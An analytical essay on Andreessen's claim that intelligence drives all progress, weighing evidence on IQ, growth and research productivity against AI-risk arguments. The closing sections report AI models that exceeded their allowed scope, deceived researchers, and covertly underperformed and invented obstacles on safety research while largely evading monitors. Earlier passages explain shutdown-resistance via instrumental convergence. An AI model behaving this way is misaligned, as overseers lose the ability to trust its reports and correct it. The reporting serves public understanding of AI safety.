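# Andreessen's claim that intelligence is the engine of all progress

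## What does Andreessen claim about intelligence?

Marc Andreessen, an American software developer turned investor, argued in two 2023 essays that intelligence is the main source of human progress and that people therefore have a duty to build artificial intelligence quickly. He published *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) on 6 June and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) on 16 October. The manifesto includes the argument in a general creed about technology and markets, which Andreessen calls techno-optimism. It contains the sentence at the centre of the dispute: "We believe intelligence is the ultimate engine of progress."

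As a student, Andreessen helped create Mosaic, which Shin (2023) describes as the first widely used web browser. He later co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, recorded in June 2023 with the technology analyst Ben Thompson, he said that the industry owed the public an explanation of its work, but that a "hysterical freakout" about AI had moved him to write, because it had reached Washington and Brussels along with demands for new laws. Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), in *Why It’s Time to Be A Techno-Optimist*, presented the manifesto as a challenge to pessimism about technology in general. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) notes that it came out eight days before Andreessen was due at a Senate forum on AI. The forum, held on 24 October 2023,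 was about innovation in AI, and *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Chuck Schumer's office, lists Andreessen among those who made statements there.

AI-risk critics worry mainly that very capable AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe. One of them, the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, addressed the same forum in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023). AI-ethics critics worry mainly about present harm, unequal benefit and the power of the companies that build AI. Nicole Gill of the campaign group Accountable Tech, for example, warned supporters before the forum that a "profit-driven, free-for-all approach" would fail workers and society. Andreessen's June essay also separates the two fears, calling extinction "AI Risk #1" and damage to society "AI Risk #2".

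He also has a financial stake in the answer. Andreessen ends the June essay by promising that his firm will back as many AI builders as it can. In January 2026 the firm announced more than $15 billion in new funds, its biggest raise ever, including $1.7 billion for AI infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion across five funds for tech startup investments* (2026). That August it added a $1.1 billion fund for chips, data centres and robotics, which Stanciuc (2026) covered in *a16z has raised $1.1bn to invest in the physical layer of AI*. Days later George and Raghuram (2026), in *Expanding the a16z Growth Fund and Platform*, put the firm's latest growth fund at $8.5 billion and listed the use of AI by businesses first among the trends they were investing in. Andreessen has also sat on Meta's board for years, as Masnick (2026) notes in *VC Bros Claimed They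 Backed Trump To Protect AI*. The firm still makes a moral case for AI. When it launched the hardware fund, it called AI humanity's most powerful problem-solving tool and its development an important social mission, according to the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN, in *a16z推出11亿机器时代基金加速AI硬件建设* (2026).

Andreessen's financial stake in AI doesn't make his argument wrong, but he treats such a stake as a reason to distrust some of his opponents. In the June essay he borrows two labels from American Prohibition to divide supporters of AI regulation into sincere "Baptists" and profiteering "Bootleggers", and he counts people paid to spread alarm about AI as Bootleggers. Alan Jacobs, a critic who annotated the essay page by page, replied that Andreessen never turns the question on himself, although he gets richer the more AI succeeds. Thompson also said he was wary of investors who "talk their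 book", and Andreessen answered with a joke about how pure all the other guests must be. If a financial stake is a reason to discount what someone says, it applies to both sides, and the argument has to be judged on its merits.

### The argument in steps

The manifesto consists mostly of short declarations beginning "We believe", and the June essay devotes more pages to AI's critics than to intelligence. But Andreessen's reasoning about intelligence can be reduced to five steps.

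1. Smarter people do better in almost every domain of life. In June Andreessen called this the "most validated core conclusion of social science" and listed eighteen outcomes, among them school results, income, longevity, parenting and life satisfaction. In October he extended the claim to "smart societies".
2. Human intelligence built civilisation. This comes from the June essay, where he credits intelligence with science, medicine, energy, art and even morality, and with a 10,000-fold rise in living standards. The October phrase "ultimate engine" compresses the same idea.
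3. AI adds to human intelligence. Both essays contain this step. In June AI is a chance to "profoundly augment" what people can do with their minds, and in October Andreessen professes belief in "Augmented Intelligence" just as much as in the artificial kind.
4. AI can therefore improve everything that people use intelligence for. The June essay has the detail: a tutor for every child, a collaborator for every scientist, an adviser for every leader, faster growth, new medicines, fewer deaths in war. The manifesto has the slogan, "universal problem solver".
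5. Developing AI is therefore a duty, and delaying it is wrong. The duty is from June, when he called the development and spread of AI a "moral obligation". The charge against delay is from October, when he wrote that any deceleration of AI will cost lives and called the preventable deaths "a form of murder".

Andreessen needs a further premise to get from those factual claims to his moral conclusion, namely that AI's harms are small or manageable. Without it, AI could improve many things and still do enough damage to outweigh the gain. He spends most of the June essay arguing for this premise. He considers five feared outcomes, rejects four (extinction, social ruin, mass unemployment and crippling inequality) and grants only that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things.

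### What the word covers

Andreessen uses "intelligence" in more than one sense. His claim that smarter people do better is about differences between individuals. Psychologists measure these differences with tests that score each person relative to others. The studies he has in mind compare those scores with how people's lives turn out.

The claim about civilisation concerns the knowledge and methods of reasoning that humanity has accumulated. In the manifesto, Andreessen explains intelligence as "ideas", which outlive the people who had them. An average chemistry student today understands reactions that baffled Isaac Newton, but nobody thinks this is because the student is cleverer. One of the manifesto's epigraphs illustrates the same difference. In it Marian Tupy, a writer on human progress, remarks that the human species is 300,000 years old and that living standards shot up only from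 the 18th century. Human brains can hardly have changed enough since then to explain the rise, but the stock of ideas plainly did change.

Andreessen also calls the market "a discovery machine, a form of intelligence". He is drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that knowledge of what people want and what they can make is scattered too widely among buyers and sellers for any central planner to collect. Prices carry it from one person to another. If this is intelligence, it is a property of the whole system, and no participant needs to be especially bright.

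Lastly, Andreessen makes claims about machine capability. In a June 2023 essay, he defined AI as a way of teaching computers to "understand, synthesize, and generate knowledge" much as people do. Three years later he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI had already reached artificial general intelligence, roughly the point at which a machine matches people across most kinds of mental work. Hale (2026) quotes him in its headline, *We crossed that about 3 months ago*. Jacobs complained that Andreessen describes AI inconsistently even within the June essay, calling it infinitely patient and compassionate when he describes the benefits, but mere code that "doesn't want" anything when he answers people who fear it.

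The argument depends on moving between these meanings. In the June essay, Andreessen moves from individuals to civilisation with a single word, "Further", which opens the paragraph on humanity's achievements. In the manifesto, he does so within a sentence by pairing "smart people" with "smart societies". The two are connected, since clever people produce many of the ideas that others inherit. But a finding that high scorers earn more than low scorers does not show how much of the rise in living standards came from the intelligence those scores measure. Some of the outcomes on his list, such as occupational status, are also partly matters of rank. If everybody became smarter by the same amount, it is not obvious that anybody would move up.

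Andreessen moves from human intelligence to AI most clearly in his Stratechery interview. He said that the thing about AI is that "it is intelligence". He then turned to a century of studies of human beings, called intelligence a "universal mechanism" for dealing with a complex world, and concluded that AI could "effectively make everybody smarter". Those studies compare people by their own abilities and don't measure what happens to the health, income or marriage of a person of average ability who gets a very able assistant. The assistant may well help, perhaps enormously, but that claim needs separate evidence.

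Andreessen also shifts from treating machines as assistants to treating them as substitutes. In the manifesto's passage on medicine, he pictures "joined human and machine intelligence", which fits the idea of augmentation. In the June essay's section on jobs, he considers a case in which machines replace all existing human labour. He expects a good result there too, but because of falling prices and new demand rather than because people become smarter.

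One passage in the manifesto treats three different quantities as intelligence. Andreessen writes that intelligence is in an "upward spiral" because markets recruit more smart people around the world, because people and machines combine into companies and networks, and because AI makes both machines and people more capable. These reasons concern the number of smart people, how people and machines are organised, and how well machines perform. All three may be rising, and perhaps each feeds the others, but the studies of individuals measured none of them.

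### Simon, Kurzweil and Land

Andreessen's manifesto gives a list of "patron saints" "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations". Much of the thinking surrounding his claim comes from three people on that list.

Andreessen takes from the economist Julian Simon the idea that people are "the ultimate resource", because more people means more creativity and more new ideas, and he imagines a population of 50 billion. As Andreessen presents it, Simon's point is about the number of minds and has little to do with how well each would do on a test. The Free Market Futurist, a sympathetic newsletter writer, took the appeal to Simon as a sign that "intelligence" in the manifesto means human intelligence, but added that Andreessen also hails artificial intelligence.

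The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil proposed the "Law of Accelerating Returns", which holds that each technological advance helps produce the next, so advances come faster and faster. Andreessen has been inconsistent about Kurzweil. In the June interview, he described a "totalizing" way of thinking with utopia at one end and doom at the other, placed Kurzweil at the utopian end, and said he wanted neither. By October he was calling for people to deliberately accelerate technology to make sure that Kurzweil's law comes true, which implies that it might not do so otherwise.

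The term "techno-capital" comes from the philosopher Nick Land. Andreessen uses it to mean technology and markets working together as a machine that produces endless growth, and he insists that this machine serves people.

### How strong is the claim?

Andreessen never quite writes that intelligence drives all progress, or that more intelligence reliably brings more progress. The phrase "ultimate engine of progress" suggests this when taken alone, and the next sentence, "Intelligence makes everything better", comes close to saying it. But elsewhere in the manifesto he also credits energy, technology and markets. He calls energy a "cornerstone resource" on the same footing as intelligence, and also the "foundational engine" of civilisation. He describes technology as the only perpetual source of growth, since populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited. He considers free markets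 the most effective way to organise a technological economy, and describes markets combined with technology as another engine. In June he wrote that people would still be living in mud huts without the application of intelligence, but in October he credited productivity growth, powered by technology, with getting them out.

These statements fit together on a modest reading, in which intelligence produces ideas, ideas become technology, energy runs the technology, and markets select what is worth making and spread it. Intelligence is then "ultimate" because it comes first. It is necessary but not sufficient, as Andreessen more or less concedes when he describes intelligence and energy as "ideas, and the power to make them real".

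Andreessen makes both modest and sweeping claims about scale. He told Stratechery that he holds what the economist Thomas Sowell called the "constrained vision", in which knowledge is limited and improvement gradual. When Thompson objected that he sounded unconstrained about the benefits of AI, Andreessen answered that they would arrive a step at a time. He professes the constrained vision again in the manifesto, shortly after proposing to put intelligence and energy in a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity".

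Andreessen's own example of nuclear power shows why the difference between the readings matters. He regards fission as a ready source of virtually unlimited clean energy. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 American nuclear plants by the year 2000, but the country did not build them. Andreessen blames bad ideas, above all the precautionary principle. On this account, people had the necessary knowledge for decades, but the progress did not come. Something else was the bottleneck, the step that limits the speed of the whole process however fast the other steps become. Andreessen allows for the same possibility with AI, since in both essays he qualifies his predictions about what it will do with the words "if we let it."

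The modest reading is consistent with all of this, but it supports much less. If intelligence is one of several necessary inputs, a large new supply of it helps most where intelligence is scarce. To conclude that a machine will improve everything, Andreessen has to hold either that a shortage of intelligence is usually the obstacle, or that enough intelligence will remove the other obstacles too. He comes closest to saying so when he declares that more technology can solve any material problem, which he supports with a list of past successes that includes vaccines, electric lighting and air conditioning.

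## Does the evidence show that intelligence drives progress?

Test scores predict how people's lives turn out, though more weakly than Andreessen's phrase "most validated core conclusion of social science" suggests. Researchers usually express the link as a correlation. For positive links, this runs from 0, when scores don't help predict an outcome, to 1, when they predict it exactly. *Intelligence and Socioeconomic Success* (Strenze, 2007) pooled studies that tested people first and recorded their achievements years later. The table gives the average correlations and two ways to read them. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in an outcome that is associated with differences in test scores. The last column, which assumes bell-shaped distributions, shows the expected rank on each outcome for someone who outscores 84% of people on the test.

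| Outcome | Correlation | Share of variation | Expected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.56 | 31% | above 71% of people |
| Occupation | 0.43 | 18% | above 67% |
| Income | 0.20 | 4% | above 58% |

Strenze also found that parents' social position and school grades predict success about as well as intelligence does. Psychologists long put the correlation between intelligence and job performance at about 0.5, but Sackett and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, cut it to 0.31 after finding that earlier researchers had over-corrected their data. Life satisfaction, which is on Andreessen's list, has the weakest link to intelligence. Veenhoven and Choi (2012), in *Does Intelligence Boost Happiness?*, reviewed 23 studies and found no correlation between people's intelligence and happiness.

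In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) estimated that each extra year of schooling adds one to five IQ points. So IQ and education are strongly linked partly because school makes people better at the tests.

### Andreessen's own figure of 0.4

In October 2025 Andreessen used this research for a different purpose, to argue that superior intelligence would not put AI in charge. He made the argument to his co-founder Ben Horowitz in the closing keynote of their firm's Runtime conference, released as the podcast episode a16z's *Beyond Chatbots* (2025). According to an unsigned summary, TeamDay's *Marc Andreessen*, he said that intelligence correlates at 0.4 with "basically everything", including income and life satisfaction, and that this leaves much unexplained.

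A correlation of 0.4 is defensible as a rough average, though it is generous for income and far too high for happiness. TeamDay takes it to mean that intelligence explains 40% of outcomes, but the correlation has to be squared, so intelligence explains 16% of the variation in outcomes. The other 84% comes from everything else, including family, personality, health, luck and measurement error. A correlation of 0.4 would still put our high scorer above about 66% of people on average, which is a large effect across millions of people.

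In the same summary, Andreessen also said the US military had found that leaders have trouble when their IQ is more than one standard deviation (15 points) above or below that of their followers. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) found something similar among middle managers in private companies. Ratings of their leadership rose with IQ up to a score of about 120 and then fell. The ratings measured how effective the managers seemed to others, which may differ from how well their decisions turned out.

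This view is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's claim, "Intelligence makes everything better". If courage, judgement of people and the willingness of others to follow matter so much that a superhuman mind would not end up in charge, they presumably also limit how much good it could do. He could fairly answer that advising people depends less on these things than ruling them does. But either way, a superhuman machine would be far outside the range of intelligence the researchers tested.

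### Do countries with higher scores grow faster?

The economist Garett Jones makes the best-known argument for the claim about "smart societies". In *Hive Mind* (2015) he argues that a country's average IQ score matters much more to its citizens than their own scores do, because people who score well tend to save and cooperate more, and their neighbours share the benefits. On this view, the modest correlations for individuals understate the effect of intelligence. In *Intelligence, Human Capital, and Economic Growth* (2006), Jones and Schneider ran 1,330 statistical models of growth with different sets of other factors. National IQ was a statistically significant predictor in 99.8% of them, and each extra point was associated with about 0.11 percentage points more growth a year. At that rate, a country with ten more points would be about 55% richer after 40 years than it would be otherwise.

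In *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?*, Hanushek and Woessmann (2012) used international school tests in mathematics and science instead of IQ. Across 50 countries between 1960 and 2000, those whose pupils scored one standard deviation higher grew about two percentage points faster a year. They also found that immigrants to the United States earned more if they had gone to school in high-scoring countries, while immigrants from the same countries who went to American schools did not gain in the same way. This is decent evidence that skills learned at school raise earnings, but weaker evidence for an effect of intelligence separate from schooling.

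The IQ figures are unreliable. Jones and Schneider took them from a collection by Tatu Vanhanen and Richard Lynn, a psychologist who advocated eugenics. For many countries, the collection relied on small or unrepresentative samples. It put the average for sub-Saharan Africa below 70. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Average IQ of Sub-Saharan Africans* (Wicherts, Dolan and van der Maas, 2010) included studies that Lynn and Vanhanen had left out and estimated the average at about 82. An error that large equals most of the IQ difference between many of the countries in the models. Even accurate scores partly reflect schooling, nutrition and disease.

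Those influences also make it hard to separate cause from effect. Rich countries can spend more on schools and children's health, so growth raises scores. Komatsu and Rappleye (2017), in *A New Global Policy Regime Founded on Invalid Statistics?*, objected that Hanushek and Woessmann had compared scores with growth over largely the same years. When they compared scores with growth in the years that followed, the relationship was much weaker.

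History provides a rough check on Jones. Pietschnig and Voracek (2015) found in *One Century of Global IQ Gains* that scores rose by roughly three points a decade over the twentieth century. If each point added 0.11 percentage points to annual growth, 50 years of such gains should have raised it by more than 1.5 percentage points. But output per hour in the United States rose by about 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973 and by only about 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Andreessen himself speaks of 50 years of stagnant productivity growth, according to a summary of one of his interviews on the podcast site StationLM. Other factors may have slowed growth by more than rising scores increased it, and psychologists disagree about whether the gains reflect real reasoning ability. Still, a country can evidently become much better at the tests without its economy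 growing faster.

### Did living standards rise 10,000-fold?

In June 2023 Andreessen credited intelligence with a roughly 10,000-fold rise in living standards since about 2000 BC. The economist Bradford DeLong's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998) covers that period. In his preferred series, the world had 27 million people in 2000 BC, each producing about $112 a year in 1990 dollars. By 2000 AD it had about 6.3 billion, each producing about $6,500. Output per person therefore rose about 58-fold and population about 230-fold, so total output, the product of the two, rose around 13,600-fold.

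Andreessen's figure of 10,000 is reasonable for growth in total output but far too high for growth in living standards, which depend on output per person. Population growth accounts for more than half of the increase in total output, if each doubling counts equally. Growth since 2000 has raised both figures, but output per person has still not grown anywhere near 10,000-fold. DeLong's early figures are educated guesses, based partly on how fast populations grew, because there are no national accounts from the Bronze Age. But for incomes to have risen 10,000-fold, they would have to have been under a dollar a year in 2000 BC.

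A better defence of Andreessen is that GDP misses much of what people gain from new inventions. Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, measured how long an ordinary worker had to work to buy a fixed amount of light, about what an old 75-watt bulb gave in an hour. It took about 40 hours in Babylon around 1750 BC, with a sesame-oil lamp; more than five hours in 1800, with tallow candles; and less than half a second in 1992, with a compact fluorescent bulb. The gain since Babylon is more than 300,000-fold, far larger than anything in the income statistics. Standard price indexes largely missed it because they compared one year's candles or lamps with the next year's and so left out most of the gain from switching technologies.

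DeLong multiplied modern incomes by four to allow for new kinds of goods, and without that adjustment his 58-fold rise would be about 15-fold. Light is an extreme case, though. A haircut takes a barber about as long as it ever did, and food and housing have improved much less than lighting. There is also no agreed figure for how much antibiotics or recorded music have improved people's lives. A careful version of Andreessen's claim would therefore say that living standards have risen at least tens of times over, and in some respects by an amount that can't be measured.

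### Clever people or accumulated culture?

Even enormous progress doesn't show that intelligence caused it. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their achievements mainly to culture, the techniques that people copy from one another and gradually improve. In his view, individuals are not nearly clever enough to work out for themselves what their societies know.

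One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which crossed Australia in 1860–61. On the way back, the explorers ran out of food in an area where the Yandruwandha people lived comfortably. They saw the Yandruwandha eating a fern called nardoo and began making flour from it, but skipped preparation steps that make it safe. Untreated nardoo destroys vitamin B1. Burke and Wills ate plenty of it and died, while their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers were intelligent and had strong reasons to solve the problem, but they lacked a recipe that generations of people had developed by trial and error, possibly without understanding its chemistry.

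Derex and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *Causal Understanding Is Not Necessary for the Improvement of Culturally Evolving Technology*. They gave people a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Each person had five tries. The next person saw the previous person's last two arrangements and the resulting speeds. The team ran 14 chains of five people this way, and another 14 in which people could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked.

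The wheels got faster down the chains of participants. To test whether understanding had grown too, the researchers showed participants pairs of wheels and asked which would be quicker. Later participants did no better than earlier ones, and the written theories didn't help. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and how they are balanced at the start, but most people noticed only one of these factors. Those who inherited a theory about one factor then explored fewer arrangements and understood less about the other.

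*Technical Reasoning Is Important for Cumulative Technological Culture* (Osiurak et al., 2021) partly repeated the experiment and found that understanding did improve along with the wheel. The question is therefore open even for this simple device, and vaccines and computer chips are far more complex than a wheel with four weights. Nobody discovered the transistor by accident through copying small improvements. Henrich's account is most convincing for the long period before modern science, where it seriously weakens the idea that individual intelligence set the pace of progress.

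Andreessen could reply that a society's shared stock of knowledge is a kind of intelligence, since he uses the word that way in the manifesto. That would bring him close to Henrich, and closer still to Julian Simon, because Henrich also thinks large, well-connected populations innovate more. But then the test-score studies would no longer support him. The cultural account doesn't clearly weaken the case for AI, since language models learn from an enormous written record of what people have worked out, and one model can pass on what it learns to millions of users.

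### Why more thinking may not bring proportionally more progress

Modern growth theory is more favorable to Andreessen's claim. Since Paul Romer's work around 1990, economists have treated ideas as the source of long-run growth, because any number of people can use the same idea at once. A better way of growing wheat helps every farmer who hears of it, unlike a tractor, which only one farmer can use at a time.

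But new ideas have become harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by how much growth each one produces. Engineers have doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while the growth produced by each unit of effort had fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

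At that rate, a tenfold increase in research effort would offset about 43 years of decline. This can be an argument for AI, since the number of human researchers can't double every 13 years forever, and machines may be the only way to keep growth going. It also suggests that a vast increase in thinking might only maintain the present pace. Naam (2026), in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, makes a related argument about AI research. He estimates that the loop in which AI helps build better AI would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he expects very rapid progress anyway and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

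Progress also depends on steps other than thinking, such as trials. Suppose a project takes ten years, six of thinking and four of trials. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the project takes 4.6 years, which is about 2.2 times faster. If AI cuts the thinking to nothing, the project still takes four years, which is 2.5 times faster. So after the tenfold speedup, further improvements in intelligence barely matter unless they also shorten the trials.

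Better thinking might also reduce the amount of testing needed. If one candidate drug in ten succeeds, a developer needs an average of ten trials for each success. An AI that picked better candidates and raised the odds to one in five would halve the number of trials, even if each still took four years. AI could also shorten trials by finding ways to detect an effect sooner. The 2.5-fold limit therefore applies only if AI speeds up thinking without reducing testing, and how far AI can exceed it depends on how much testing it can save.

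AI's own history is a good example of a long wait between an idea and its success. StationLM's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that Andreessen called AI an "80-year overnight success" in an April 2026 podcast. He pointed out that researchers described the neural network in 1943, and that some spent whole careers on AI and died before it worked. Its success does vindicate their ideas, as he says, but for most of those decades nobody had the computing power or the data to make the ideas work, however clever the researchers were.

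### What happened when AI got much better

By late 2026, real projects showed the contrast between thinking and testing. On 18 October, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The next day the proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI published both versions on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result also settles two other central conjectures in every dimension. Human mathematicians had settled one of them in three dimensions only the year before.

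Mathematics has almost no bottleneck like the one in the ten-year example, because checking a proof takes only more thinking, which computers can also do. Medicine is different because drugs must be tested in people. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs. The company says it took about 18 months to get from a biological target to a chosen compound. Tests in people had begun by early 2022. The first patient in the Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, received the drug on 9 September 2026 (*Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, 2026). The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

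That makes about eight years of human testing after a year and a half of design. An AI that designed the drug in an afternoon would have shortened the whole process by less than a fifth. Some of the eight years may be needless paperwork, but lungs scar slowly, so doctors usually have to follow patients for about a year to tell whether a drug has slowed the damage.

There is direct evidence, of a kind the studies of human intelligence could not supply, that AI makes people more productive at ordinary work. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The less skilled agents gained the most, while the best got slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The assistant was primitive by 2026 standards, so the gains from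 current models could well be larger. Brown (2026), in *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*, reports that technology executives at a Federal Reserve conference in November 2026 described major productivity gains. But technology firms are among the places where AI faces the fewest obstacles.

Andreessen agrees about the obstacles. At the same conference he warned that regulation could limit AI's effect on the economy. *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026) had argued in June that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, not technological. He was bluntest on the April podcast, where he estimated that about 35% of the American economy requires some kind of professional licence and called the professions cartels. He said dockworkers had gone on strike and won a promise of no further automation, although only about 25,000 of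 them work on the docks. He also said that AI's utopians and doomers are both "far too optimistic", since they assume that eight billion people will change their behaviour because a technology makes it possible.

This is far from a "universal problem solver". Andreessen would say that the barriers are political choices and that he wants them removed, which is consistent with the "if we let it" of 2023. His position still means that he no longer thinks a shortage of intelligence is the main obstacle in healthcare, law, housing and education, which he names as the worst cases. In June 2023 he promised every child an AI tutor. In April 2026 he said there was no chance of changing what happens in American public classrooms, because the teachers oppose it and the state has a monopoly. He said the only way round them was to build an entirely new school system.

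## Would more intelligent machines make the world better?

Even if teachers, dockworkers and licensing boards all stopped resisting AI, more intelligent machines might still do harm, depending on what people used them for and what goals the machines themselves ended up pursuing. Andreessen expects AI to make war less deadly because he blames needless bloodshed on commanders who decide under pressure with poor information, and he thinks AI advisers would help them decide better. Jacobs answered in his notes that countries at war often kill many people deliberately. A brilliant adviser would be as useful to a general who wants many deaths as to one who wants few.

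### Intelligence and goals

AI-risk critics make the same point about the machine's own goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named it the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph, where a point's position on one doesn't determine its position on the other.

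Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A machine could be very intelligent in this sense and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Some philosophers would object that a truly rational being would see how pointless that is. Bostrom can accept this, because they mean more by "rational" than he means by "intelligent". Even if there are moral truths that any fully rational mind would obey, a machine could plan superbly without grasping them, and it would still be powerful.

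More capable machines would not necessarily make the world better. In the studies behind Andreessen's list, people who score high on intelligence tests tend to earn more and live longer, but nearly everybody wants money and a long life, and more intelligent people are somewhat better at getting what they want. A machine's intelligence would help people in the same way only if the machine pursued what people want, or at least did what they ask.

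The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. Developers train language models on human writing and reward helpful answers, which is some reason to expect fairly agreeable behaviour. In 2012 Bostrom thought it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal, like counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values. That is less obvious now that language models can discuss human values fluently, but a system can describe a value accurately without acting on it.

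Bostrom's companion idea, instrumental convergence, is that machines with very different final goals share some intermediate goals. The sand-counter can't count if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even though it has no fear of death. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal.

### Patel's reply

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Andreessen earlier that year, replied to the first essay in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* (2023). He agreed that technology has hugely improved people's lives, that critics exaggerate the dangers of misinformation and inequality, that regulation often backfires, and that it would be bad if China overtook the United States in AI. But he objected that Andreessen never engages with misalignment, the problem of an AI system pursuing goals that its makers or users did not intend.

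The essay supports his claim. Andreessen discusses "AI alignment" at length, but he takes it to mean stopping models from producing hate speech and misinformation, and he compares it to the fights over social media moderation. "Whose human values?" is a fair question about a chatbot's politics, but it doesn't help an engineer who can't get a system to pursue anyone's values reliably.

Andreessen also relies on the fact that people own and control AI. Patel answered that the people who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant didn't want it to melt down. They owned the reactor and still lost control of it, even though it had no mind of its own.

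He thought AI could be worse because it might become more powerful than any human being. Andreessen's own premises support that concern. If intelligence took humanity from mud huts to microchips, a machine with far more of it could be very powerful, which makes a toaster a poor comparison. He predicts that AI will probably be "the control layer for everything in the world", and that the rules for how it operates may matter more than anything ever has. He means this as a warning against censorship, but it is at least as good a reason to worry about whether the control layer does what its owners intend.

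Andreessen could reply that AI will remain an assistant, and he still describes it that way. *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*, which summarizes Andreessen and Rogan (2026), reports that he described AI as a layer of "cognitive augmentation" more than a replacement for people. But he also told Rogan that AI had reached artificial general intelligence, and companies now give models long tasks to finish alone. He could instead argue, as he did in his 2025 remarks on leadership, that intelligence confers less power than people think, but that would make it harder to call intelligence the ultimate engine of progress.

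Although Point Nine is also a venture capital firm that backs AI companies, its reply to Andreessen, *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, objected to his dismissal of the safety risks. It agreed completely with him about the benefits.

### "AI doesn't want"

Andreessen calls the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", meaning that it gives AI a property that only a different kind of thing can have. He argues that animals compete because billions of years of evolution shaped them to, whereas AI is "math – code – computers", which people build, own and use. It "doesn't want", has no goals and isn't alive. He also calls the fear unscientific, asking what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. The usual answer, he complains, is "You can't prove it won't happen!" He likens people who worry about AI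 risk to an apocalyptic cult, but even if that comparison were fair, it wouldn't make them wrong. Three weeks later he discussed evolution and alignment with Sam Harris on Harris's podcast, in *Debating the Future of AI* (2023).

Andreessen's point about evolution is correct, and Bostrom makes it too. Bostrom warns readers not to project animal drives onto machines, and says an artificial mind need not care about survival or status. The danger he describes comes from planning, which doesn't require those drives.

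A chess program is a small example of goal-like behaviour. It is mathematics and code, it never evolved, and it isn't alive, yet it defends its king and disrupts its opponent's plans because those moves lead to a win. Whether it "wants" to win is a question about words, or possibly about consciousness. The important question for safety is whether a system steers towards some outcome and finds another route when blocked, which it can do without feeling anything.

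Calling AI "a computer program like any other" is also misleading. Developers write a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until a language model's outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They then run tests to find out how the model behaves. Jacobs mentions chatbots that invented court rulings and insisted the rulings were real, which nobody had designed them to do.

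Jacobs, objecting to the "infinitely compassionate" tutor, predicted that Andreessen would never explain how a machine could have every human virtue and no vices. If Andreessen replied that "compassionate" only describes how the tutor behaves, then "deceptive" could also describe how a machine behaves, and he couldn't dismiss that by saying the machine has no feelings. Jacobs himself sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he thinks Andreessen gave no real argument against the possibility.

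### What tests found in 2026

Andreessen has a point that claims about AI risk can be hard to test. Nobody can run an experiment on human extinction, and some people who warn about AI risk make predictions too vague to be proven wrong. But the claim that AI could cause extinction depends on smaller claims that people can test, such as whether models exceed their instructions or deceive the people supervising them.

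OpenAI now tests for the first of these by giving a model a difficult or impossible task and checking whether it goes beyond the target it is allowed to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it in September because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Reuters reported that it had fallen short in alignment tests. Gangwar (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted outside its assigned tasks.

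In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had watched it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of graded items when OpenAI presented the work as research on making AI more capable, and about 10% when OpenAI presented it as safety research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance, and the company didn't find its exact cause.

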